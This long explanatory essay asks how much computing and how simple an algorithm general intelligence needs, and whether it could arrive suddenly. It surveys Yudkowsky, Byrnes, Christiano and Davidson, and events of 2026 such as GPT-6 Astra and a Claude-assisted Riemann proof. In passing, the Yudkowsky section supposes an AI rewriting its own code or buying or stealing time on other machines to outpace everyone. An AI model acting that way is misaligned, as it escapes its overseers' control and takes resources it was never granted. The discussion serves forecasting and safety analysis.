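# How much computing and how simple an algorithm general intelligence needs, and whether it could arrive suddenly

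## The two unknown quantities, and what counts as a sudden jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. Its arrival is hard to forecast partly because nobody knows how much computation it needs or how short or simple its program could be. Both quantities bear on whether AGI would continue a visible trend or arrive as a leap that nobody could have predicted from that trend.

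If the program is simple but nobody has found it yet, and existing computers are strong enough to run it, its discovery could greatly increase ability at once. If researchers already have the right program and lack only the hardware, ability should climb gradually, because chips and data centres improve at rates anyone can plot. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, draws this distinction and adds that some people expect a jump even in the second case.

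The term AGI is loosely defined. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marks the onset of AGI, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is narrower than the broader definition, "essentially all intellectual work", because it covers only paid work and only most of it, but it also sets a higher standard of performance, since the system has to outperform people rather than match them. Estimates of what AGI requires can therefore vary considerably with the definition.

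### Amounts and rates of computing

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The two differ as distance differs from speed. A computation takes twice as long at half the FLOP/s, just as a trip takes twice as long at half the speed.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros), or 3 × 10²² FLOP over a year. These figures come from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. A job of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore take one H100 about 33,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s would take four months at full speed, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster don't run at full speed. People often confuse FLOP/s, which is a rate,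 with FLOP, which is an amount. A footnote in *GATE* itself spells out FLOP as operations per second while using it for an amount.

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into making a system learn before anyone uses it. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate one trained copy, usually at human speed. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, since developers can train a network once and then copy its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as often as they like. Running is a recurring cost because every use takes more compute.

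By convention, training compute includes only the final training run, not the experiments before it. This affects comparisons between models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if the experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. AI Impacts counts the search for a workable design separately, and supposes that it takes much more computing than training, which in turn takes much more than running the system.

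So the question of how much computing AGI needs has at least three answers. An estimate of the brain's processing rate, for example, is an estimate of running compute, and doesn't tell us how much compute a machine would need for learning. Training and running compute also trade off against each other, because a model that works longer on each problem can match one that had more training. According to *GATE*, a ten- to hundredfold increase in running compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute, but this substitution stops working after a few factors of ten. Beyond that, a hard enough task needs a bigger training run.

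Training an AGI would take much more computing than running one copy, so the same hardware could run many copies once training ended. If one copy needed a single H100, the hundred thousand chips that trained it could run a hundred thousand copies the next day. AI Impacts doubts that this would be a jump in its own right, because the copies would normally replace software that was only slightly worse and already ran on just as many machines. Mass copying could enlarge a jump that had another cause, but it seems unlikely to start one.

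### What "simple" can mean

A learning algorithm is the procedure a system uses to turn experience into skill. The learned content is the resulting knowledge and skill, stored in a brain's synapses or a network's weights. The two can differ enormously in size. In current AI, the weights adjusted during training often number in the trillions, according to *GATE*. Researchers who think general intelligence has a simple core mean that the learning algorithm is simple, and they can accept that an adult or a trained model knows a great deal.

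Even when describing only the procedure, people switch between several senses of "simple". The plainest is having few lines of code, which is a poor measure because one line can call a library containing a million others. Description length avoids this problem by counting the bits in the shortest program that specifies something, including any library the program relies on.

An algorithm can also be simple in the sense that it rests on few ideas. A program can contain only two or three insights and still run to many thousands of lines of routine code. AI Impacts uses "simple" in roughly this sense when it sets out the argument that general intelligence might rest on one algorithm. According to that argument, inventors reach a simple technology in a small number of steps, perhaps only one, and if the technology is valuable, each step may add a lot of value.

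A short algorithm can still be very hard to find. A thousand bits hold only about 125 characters of text, but there are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of that length, too many for any computer to try in turn. People search with clues, but the clues can be missing for a very long time. For thousands of years, the standard ways of multiplying large numbers took an effort that grew as the square of the number of digits. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster way that fits in a few lines and uses only school algebra. A short algorithm for general intelligence could be undiscovered in the same way. Or someone could have published it already, to little notice, because it beats its rivals only on hardware that its inventor did not have. In that case the two unknown quantities are linked, since the amount of computing available determines when anyone can recognise the right program.

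### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer do more with the same chips, so counting FLOP alone misses part of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the efficiency gain as the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability. Effective compute is the FLOP a developer uses multiplied by that factor.

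If training compute grows 3.6-fold in a year and methods become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 × 3, or about 11. At the end of that year, a developer can build a system that would have needed about 11 times the original compute with the old methods. After a second year of the same growth, the factor is about 117.

The real figures are probably larger, and much less certain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of the efficiency gain, each roughly 3 to 4 times a year, including one from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's article of February 2026 gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Combining that with 5-fold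 growth in training compute gives 50-fold growth in effective compute a year, with a range from 10-fold to 250-fold. These estimates cover the recent past, for which there are models to examine, and forecasts of how much effective compute AGI will need start from them.

An improvement may also help a great deal in a large training run and hardly at all in a small one. *GATE* acknowledges that a single number cannot show this difference.

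### Sudden and fast

A sudden jump, which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, happens when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new system scores 50 points above the trend, the jump is five years. AI Impacts gives the example of a long-running rating list for chess programs, where 2007 brought a bit over five years of progress at once. The group focuses mostly on jumps of more than about ten years, which it finds rare among past technologies.

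Deciding how to extend the old trend takes judgement, and the method breaks down at the start of a trend. The number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, and under this method that is infinitely many years of progress in a day. AI Impacts excludes such cases as common and uninteresting, but it separately considers whether AGI might start out high on some measure that matters.

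Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as a sudden jump depends on the measure. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, the player has to work out how each puzzle behaves without being given rules or instructions. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that AI scores on this test rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in about half a year, while the human average is 48%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 166 on this index, up from a previous best of 164. The record has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point gain is about seven weeks of progress at that rate.

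The index is the better guide to general ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 had been close to zero, so there was hardly any trend to measure a jump against, which is the same scooter problem as before. But an index that averages many tests will also smooth over a real jump in one skill, which would be misleading if that skill were the important one. The index has moved more sharply since then. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above what the trend before Astra predicted. Measured from Astra's 166, and allowing for the ten weeks in between, the excess is at most about five months of progress.

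Progress can be very fast without being sudden in this sense. If ability doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but no single month would depart from the trend. A milder speed-up has already happened. According to Epoch AI, the index record has climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), while models without that ability have gained 6 points a year. Some writers would call an abrupt change of pace like this a discontinuity too, but it involves no single large jump, and the years-of-progress measure does not count it.

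Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, could also be very short without a sudden jump. AI systems that help build better AI systems could speed up progress even if each step was only a little larger than the last. AI Impacts concedes that a fast enough loop of this kind would look much like a jump to the people living through it. The distinction still matters in practice, because it arguably takes a large jump for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or for a single deployment to decide the outcome. If progress is continuous, other people will already have slightly weaker systems.

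### From Good to late 2026

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued in the 1970s that AI research was short of computing power, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later extrapolated the falling price of computation to the point where computers would match the brain. *GATE* describes all three as expecting large breakthroughs once computing power neared certain thresholds. That description fits Moravec and Kurzweil better than Good, whose best-known argument depends on the machine's ability to design better machines.

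In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Studies of "scaling laws" in 2020 and 2022 then found that simple formulas predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. After that, few people could argue that computing hardly mattered, but it was still unclear how much of it AGI needs and how much clever algorithms could replace.

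The largest training runs have now reached nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, the New York Times's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which is based on Epoch AI's estimates and cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. That is about fifty times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If Astra is the onset of AGI, as OpenAI describes it, then a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP is enough with the methods of 2026. This puts an upper limit on one of the two unknowns, the amount of computing needed, but doesn't show how much less a better algorithm could use.

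Some researchers expect general intelligence to have a simple core that runs on little hardware, and to arrive suddenly once someone discovers that core. Others think the amount of computing determines how fast ability grows, so that it rises steadily as developers use more. Others hold that intelligence consists of many separate parts that developers have to build and fit together one by one.

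## The first view: a simple algorithm on little hardware, arriving suddenly

Ten or twenty years ago, people who pictured a sudden jump usually imagined a small team writing a program that improved itself. Within days or months, on very little hardware, the program would go from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the best-known advocate of this view. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended a version of it in 2025, when most of his colleagues thought the success of language models had refuted it. His version also involves a small team and modest hardware, but he thinks the jump would come even if the program never improved itself.

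### Yudkowsky's self-improving machine

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast I. J. Good's intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment. An AI can invest mental work in getting more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more mental work. The question is how much more it can do for each unit of work it invests.

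To show how sharply the outcome depends on that return, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi ran the reactor at k = 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for him to shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a bomb, k might be 2.3, which turns one neutron into about 4,000 in ten generations.

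Yudkowsky uses k only to sort the positions people take, and says he is not arguing that minds behave like uranium. With k below 1, self-improvement dies out. For example, if w units of work bring a return equal to the natural logarithm of w, a thousand units return 6.908, and reinvesting those 6.908 raises the return only to 6.915. With k slightly above 1, AI adds its labour to the world economy and growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson. With k far above 1, the first machine to start improving itself pulls far ahead of everyone else.

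He defends the last of these positions mainly with an argument from evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially growing effort. People have also never been able to use their discoveries, such as farming, science and computers, to redesign their own brains, and their neurons have run at the same speed throughout. An AI could rewrite its own code, or buy or steal time on other machines, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. A hardware overhang, meaning computing power already in place beyond what the new algorithm needs, would let each round of improvement follow the last within days.

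Yudkowsky himself calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. It also concerns natural selection, which changes brains from outside, while k depends on how well a mind can improve its own design. Nobody had any data on that in 2013. The case for a small team has a more important gap, because the loop can't start until a machine is already good at AI research, and high returns on reinvestment are no reason to think that a few people with a few computers could build one. To do that, they would need a starting program simple enough to find and able to run on the little hardware they have.

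### Byrnes's case for a simple core

Byrnes argues directly for this view. He uses "AGI" in a strict sense, for a system that could write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. He compares it with humans as a group, who have built such companies without help from any other intelligent being, rather than with individuals, most of whom work under a manager and very few of whom could do this. In 2025 he judged that groups of language models were nowhere near building such a company on their own.

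Byrnes starts his argument from the human brain. Eight billion people have brains of basically the same design, which has produced farming, science and rockets without being changed. Farming may be a weak example, since hunter-gatherers had long burned land and encouraged food plants, but nothing on the African savannah selected for the ability to build rockets. So the brain must have a learning algorithm that can master subjects it was never adapted to. Byrnes believes that this algorithm runs mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that it must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome.

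The claim is about the learning algorithm, and Byrnes doesn't expect a new AGI to know everything. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it couldn't answer questions about it. But after a day of reading and trying out the code, it would understand the subject better than an expert.

He thinks language models lack this algorithm, and that developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and labour. He expects that developers who wanted a language model to run a restaurant would collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for training. People learn to run restaurants without either. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours with the brain they already have.

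Some of Byrnes's readers object that brains are far messier than language models, which makes them odd evidence for something simpler. He can answer that the mess is mostly biology and learned content. But the phrase "simple core" can still mislead, because the procedure for training a language model is already short enough to describe in a few pages. Byrnes's algorithm doesn't have to be shorter than that, but it does have to be more general and do far more with each operation.

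In the boldest part of the case, Byrnes guesses, from his views on what the brain computes, that human-level AI at human speed needs about one consumer gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a games computer), and that this would be enough for training as well as for running. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run used some 50,000 times that much.

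He expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which would get through 2 × 10²² FLOP in about three weeks. That agrees with his guess that training from scratch to adult level would take "a couple weeks". The machine would have to learn roughly 500 times faster than a person growing up, well above the hundredfold speed-up he gives as a minimum. If he is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and the overhang would be vast. On arithmetic alone, a cluster of a hundred thousand H100s could finish the training run in a little over three minutes.

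### Thirty person-years

Byrnes thinks that once the new approach is "clearly relevant" to AGI, getting to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He thinks this would take at most two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run might go from clear relevance to superintelligence, perhaps within a week. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, estimates millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

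He needs no self-improvement to get there, and he explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

An AI's rate of improvement is optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, the effort each further improvement takes. Many people who expect language models to reach superintelligence also expect a short takeoff. They think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems will join the research and increase optimization power even faster. Byrnes expects a short takeoff because he thinks recalcitrance is low. If 30 person-years of work remain, 30 people can finish it in a year without help from AI. Finishing three million person-years of work in a year would take the equivalent of three million researchers, which only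 AI could supply.

So Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether the jump or self-improvement comes first. He agrees that AI might end up improving itself, but he thinks this would only shorten the end of a period that was already short. In his view, an AI that was excellent at AI research would have become so through a general competence that made it excellent at everything else too, so the jump would already have happened.

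The formula defines recalcitrance as whatever effort each improvement turns out to need, so it is true by definition and can't help anyone choose between thirty person-years and three million. Byrnes bases his number on his belief in a simple core, and he offers it as a guess.

The figure of 30 person-years also depends heavily on where he starts counting. He counts a new approach as clearly relevant only once it uses language and does valuable intellectual work that language models can't do, and he says that getting that far would take most of the effort. Nearly all of the development would therefore happen in an obscure research field. A specialist who followed that field closely might see years of steady progress where everyone else saw nothing until a superintelligence appeared. As language models improve, a new approach also has to be more capable before anyone notices it, which leaves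 a smaller gap between being noticed and being superintelligent.

### Why human level would not be a stopping place

Byrnes thinks language models lead people to expect that a new kind of AI would spend a few years at about the level of an ordinary person. Language models learn mainly by imitation, training on huge amounts of human writing and learning to continue it. Imitation takes them quickly to what people already know, but in his view it also naturally limits them to about that level.

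A system that learned without imitating would have neither that shortcut nor that ceiling. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go purely by playing against itself. Bringing a program like that up to the standard of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but taking it far beyond any human takes very little more, because nothing in its training makes the human level special. Byrnes sees the same independence from imitation in children, such as the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical language when they had none around them.

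He adds that intelligence could go well beyond the human level. A machine version of the brain's algorithm could have more neurons and run faster, and developers could copy it and merge what the copies had learned. He also thinks it could be more interested in ideas than in status and gossip.

The comparison with AlphaZero is weaker than it looks, because a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few hours. Someone founding a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. A machine that taught itself from scratch could slow down wherever experience became scarce or hard to get, and that might happen below human level or above it. Byrnes can reply that people learn to run companies from one lifetime's experience, so the brain's algorithm must manage with little data. That is a fair reply, but it again relies on evidence from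 the brain, and AlphaZero adds no evidence for it.

### Why nobody has found it

A method this powerful would be worth a fortune, and companies have spent billions of dollars on AI. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies are rarely invented long after they become possible. His exceptions are wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The bats and suitcases are weak evidence, because hardly anyone was looking for them. Byrnes admits that the chain reaction had to wait for basic discoveries in physics, but he argues that some missing piece of understanding could be holding up AGI in the same way. A closer parallel is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Statisticians were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

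Another possible explanation is that experiments on the right scale became affordable only recently, though this fits badly with Byrnes's own figures. By one estimate made in reply to him, a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which may be about as much computing as a brain does while growing up, cost around $200,000 in 2025 and will cost around $30,000 by 2030. But Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP would have cost only about $13,000 in 2025, and OpenAI could afford a thousand times that much computing for GPT-4 in 2022. If he is right, researchers have had enough hardware for some years and still lack the right algorithm.

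Researchers have also tried many alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Several, such as Mamba and RWKV, roughly match it, and none clearly beats it. Some people conclude that the choice of design hardly matters and that the amount of computing limits performance. But these designs could equally share a weakness, since developers train all of them to imitate text and the search so far has mostly covered similar approaches.

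### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In 2025 it was still unproven, despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes concluded that people can fail for a very long time to find something that exists, and that something very hard to find may still be simple.

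On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude. It was written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the first lesson holds up well, because the proof existed all along and mathematicians had missed it for 167 years.

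The second lesson has held up less well so far. The proof ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. Before then, volunteers had tried to trim the original by deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), this could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. So a rewrite could avoid nearly all of the original code, even though the proof had been using it. The first working form of an idea can be a very poor guide to how complicated the idea is, and Byrnes would say the same about language models.

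But a 76,000-line proof is not simple, and that count leaves out Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that both versions build on. A description length would have to include the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses. Human-readable accounts are also still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the key inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves out the arithmetic bound it depends on.

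If "simple" means resting on few ideas, the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is simple in some ways but not in others. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the whole argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations of it, but the estimate draws on several advanced theories. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of its links joined one field to another. Zador, who says he is no mathematician, reports that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics and compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of a chess computer.

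On present evidence, then, the example fits "many known parts in a new combination" better than "one simple insight". An elegant proof may yet emerge, since *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In any case, the length of a proof doesn't determine the length of a learning algorithm. Karatsuba's multiplication is now the better example of a short method that people overlooked for millennia.

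The way the proof was found fits less well with Byrnes's view. He had expected language models to remain helpful tools, in the same class as programming software, and he doubted that they would find the next approach to AI. Alpöge supplied the starting ideas and guided the work, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is unclear how much of the credit is his. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) guesses that Alpöge's skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing both played a part. Whatever his share, a system of the kind that Byrnes considers a dead end helped to find something that generations of experts had missed. If a simple core for intelligence is similarly hidden, language models might find that too. Byrnes's answer is that he cares about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

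The proof also came as a surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI's abilities jumped suddenly. Many forecasters rarely update their numbers, as Mowshowitz notes, and AI had been solving harder and harder problems for months. The proof also came from one of the largest AI companies, not from someone's basement.

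### Will language models get there first?

Byrnes's whole scenario depends on his forecast that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever data, training or supporting software developers add. In 2025 he stated this flatly and didn't argue for it, though he allowed that he could be wrong and expected the world to find out quite soon. In December 2026, two weeks after the Riemann proof, he repeated in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

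In mathematics, at least, the models have passed the limit he described. Williams (2026) lists the results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, which carries the same million-dollar prize as Riemann, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. The Riemann proof followed in November. None of these results was available for the models to imitate. The models probably passed the limit partly because developers no longer rely on imitation alone, and also reward models for answers that a computer can check.

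The limit, if there is one, may be whether answers can be checked. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but there is no comparable test for whether a business plan is good. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, is more alarmed. He expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is well short of weapons grade but worrying because the same process might enrich it further.

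Byrnes can fit the mathematics into his own account. A search across a dozen fields that produces 17 million lines looks like the work of a system with immense learned content and plenty of computing, which needn't have a better way of learning. His view predicts, more specifically, that a language model put into an unfamiliar job will not master it by doing it for a few months, as a person would, unless engineers first build the training for it. Theorems don't test that prediction. If models routinely start to master unfamiliar jobs as people do, the simple core might still exist, and discovering it could still make AI thousands of times cheaper to train, but AGI would already have arrived without it, on very large amounts of hardware.

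## The second and third views: computing sets the pace, or intelligence has many parts

People expect AGI to arrive gradually for two different reasons. Some think computing sets the pace. They can accept that the learning algorithm is short, because they expect rich, competing developers to build a weaker version of any powerful system first. Others think intelligence has many parts and that there is no single algorithm to find. Evidence against one of these views may not weaken the other.

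### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who pioneered training AI on human feedback, made the best-known case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people want the thing, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will build the worse version first. So before anyone has an AI that could transform the world in months, someone will have one that could do it in years, and will be making money from it.

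Christiano defined takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, a definition people could in principle check. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the later debate. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which no large economy has sustained. People usually call Christiano's view "slow takeoff", but it implies that AI will change the world earlier than it would under the rival view, because the weaker systems that come first matter too.

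The argument is economic. Suppose a company can raise a billion dollars to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have profited by raising half a billion for a system that merely transformed the world, and would have had six months of enormous profits. This argument applies only in fields where many people are looking for such opportunities. Christiano accepts that a neglected field can leap forward when a large company moves in, and he explains AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, this way. Before AlphaGo, the field was so neglected that a single programmer could write one of the leading Go programs.

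So he was also forecasting investment. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research, and he expected this to reach hundreds of billions or trillions before AI could run its own development. He conceded that if the world had spent $100 billion in all of history and then spent a trillion in one year, he would move towards Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. AI might double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Progress eventually becomes very fast, but when AI overtakes human researchers, the two are working at about the same speed. He therefore expected AI's usefulness to take roughly a year to double at that point, whereas Yudkowsky's picture suggested weeks or less.

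### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, Tom Davidson quantified this view. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year if they made it a priority, so slow adoption doesn't count. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so the 20% starting point already represents work worth about $10 trillion a year.

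Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train the 20% system. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. The evidence is thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guesses from his sense of their abilities that two more steps of that size might cover the distance, a factor of 90,000. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller number. People with 10% larger brains have about 5 more IQ points on average, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, and a network ten times as large might need a hundred times the training compute. Davidson admits that this extrapolates far beyond the data.

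The speed depends on how fast algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and developers increase their spending. He estimates that with human effort alone, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, or 10,000-fold in eight years. A more careful version of the estimate, which includes extra bottlenecks, gives twelve years.

Davidson then lets AI do some of the work. If AI takes over half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. With many copies of the AI working on the automated half, output might rise at most eightfold, because people still have to do the rest. At 75% automation, the gain is between 4-fold and about 60-fold. Faster research produces more effective compute, which automates more tasks, and this shortens the twelve years to five. When Davidson runs the model many times with inputs drawn from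 across his ranges, the median falls to about three years. This is partly because an AGI that is easy to train requires less growth in effective compute, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

| Chance that it takes less time than this | Model, whole economy | Model, AI research only | Davidson's own estimate, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 years |
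| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 14.6 years | 20 years |

He expects superintelligence within another year, since AGI would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold.

None of this tests whether progress will be gradual, because Davidson assumes it will be. In his framework, some amount of computing would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms only reduce that amount. The framework doesn't account for a new kind of learning algorithm. Davidson allowed for jumps by adjusting the results by eye, which is the main reason his own estimate gives a 10% chance of less than four months.

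The model's inputs are also out of date, so its dates no longer hold, though its structure may. Davidson's median guess, which he shares with the biological anchors forecast, was that AGI would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he put the 20% system at 10³². GPT-6 Astra's training run took nearly 10²⁷. If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2026, that run was worth about 10³³ FLOP in 2020 terms, and we have already passed the 20% mark. If they improved threefold a year, it was worth only about 7 × 10²⁹, and the mark is about two years away at the recent growth in computing. If Astra really is the onset of AGI, then even at the faster rate AGI needed no more than a thousandth of the computing Davidson guessed.

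### Inventions that do nothing until they work

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running reply to Christiano's essay, and the two then argued for several hours in an online chat. Yudkowsky granted that there is always an earlier, weaker version of a technology, but denied that its effect has to be proportionate. An hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced next to nothing. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed of their successful plane. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a currency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

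Progress can also be smooth on one measure and abrupt on the one people care about. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything. Afterwards, both years fit a regular curve if plotted on the right scale.

Yudkowsky doubted that weaker systems would show up in economic output at all. Regulators may take years to approve an AI that can already drive cars or design medicines. He thought output might keep growing at about 5% a year until the day an AI killed everyone. This is a good objection to Christiano's test, because the two men could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about output. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's argument, since plenty of valuable work, including programming, doesn't require approval.

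His last point was that the many investors in a large field can all narrowly miss the right approach. Companies were spending heavily on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly any were building Go programs. On Christiano's view, nobody should be able to spend a billion dollars on the crucial method before someone else has spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky thinks the history of technology is full of exceptions.

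Christiano replied that those cases mostly come from small fields whose first products were worth little. The Wright Flyer was barely useful, and aircraft became important only after decades of investment. In his experience, people build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would have a major impact, and then improve it. The two also disagreed about chimpanzees and humans, whose achievements differ vastly even though their brains differ little. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and would not miss such an easy improvement.

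They had trouble finding anything to bet on. They came closest with Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released. Christiano guessed that it would soon earn less than $10 million a year and that this would double annually, reaching at most $160 million by 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of a billion dollars a year. Christiano badly underestimated the growth, though he was right that the early products would earn little and the later ones more.

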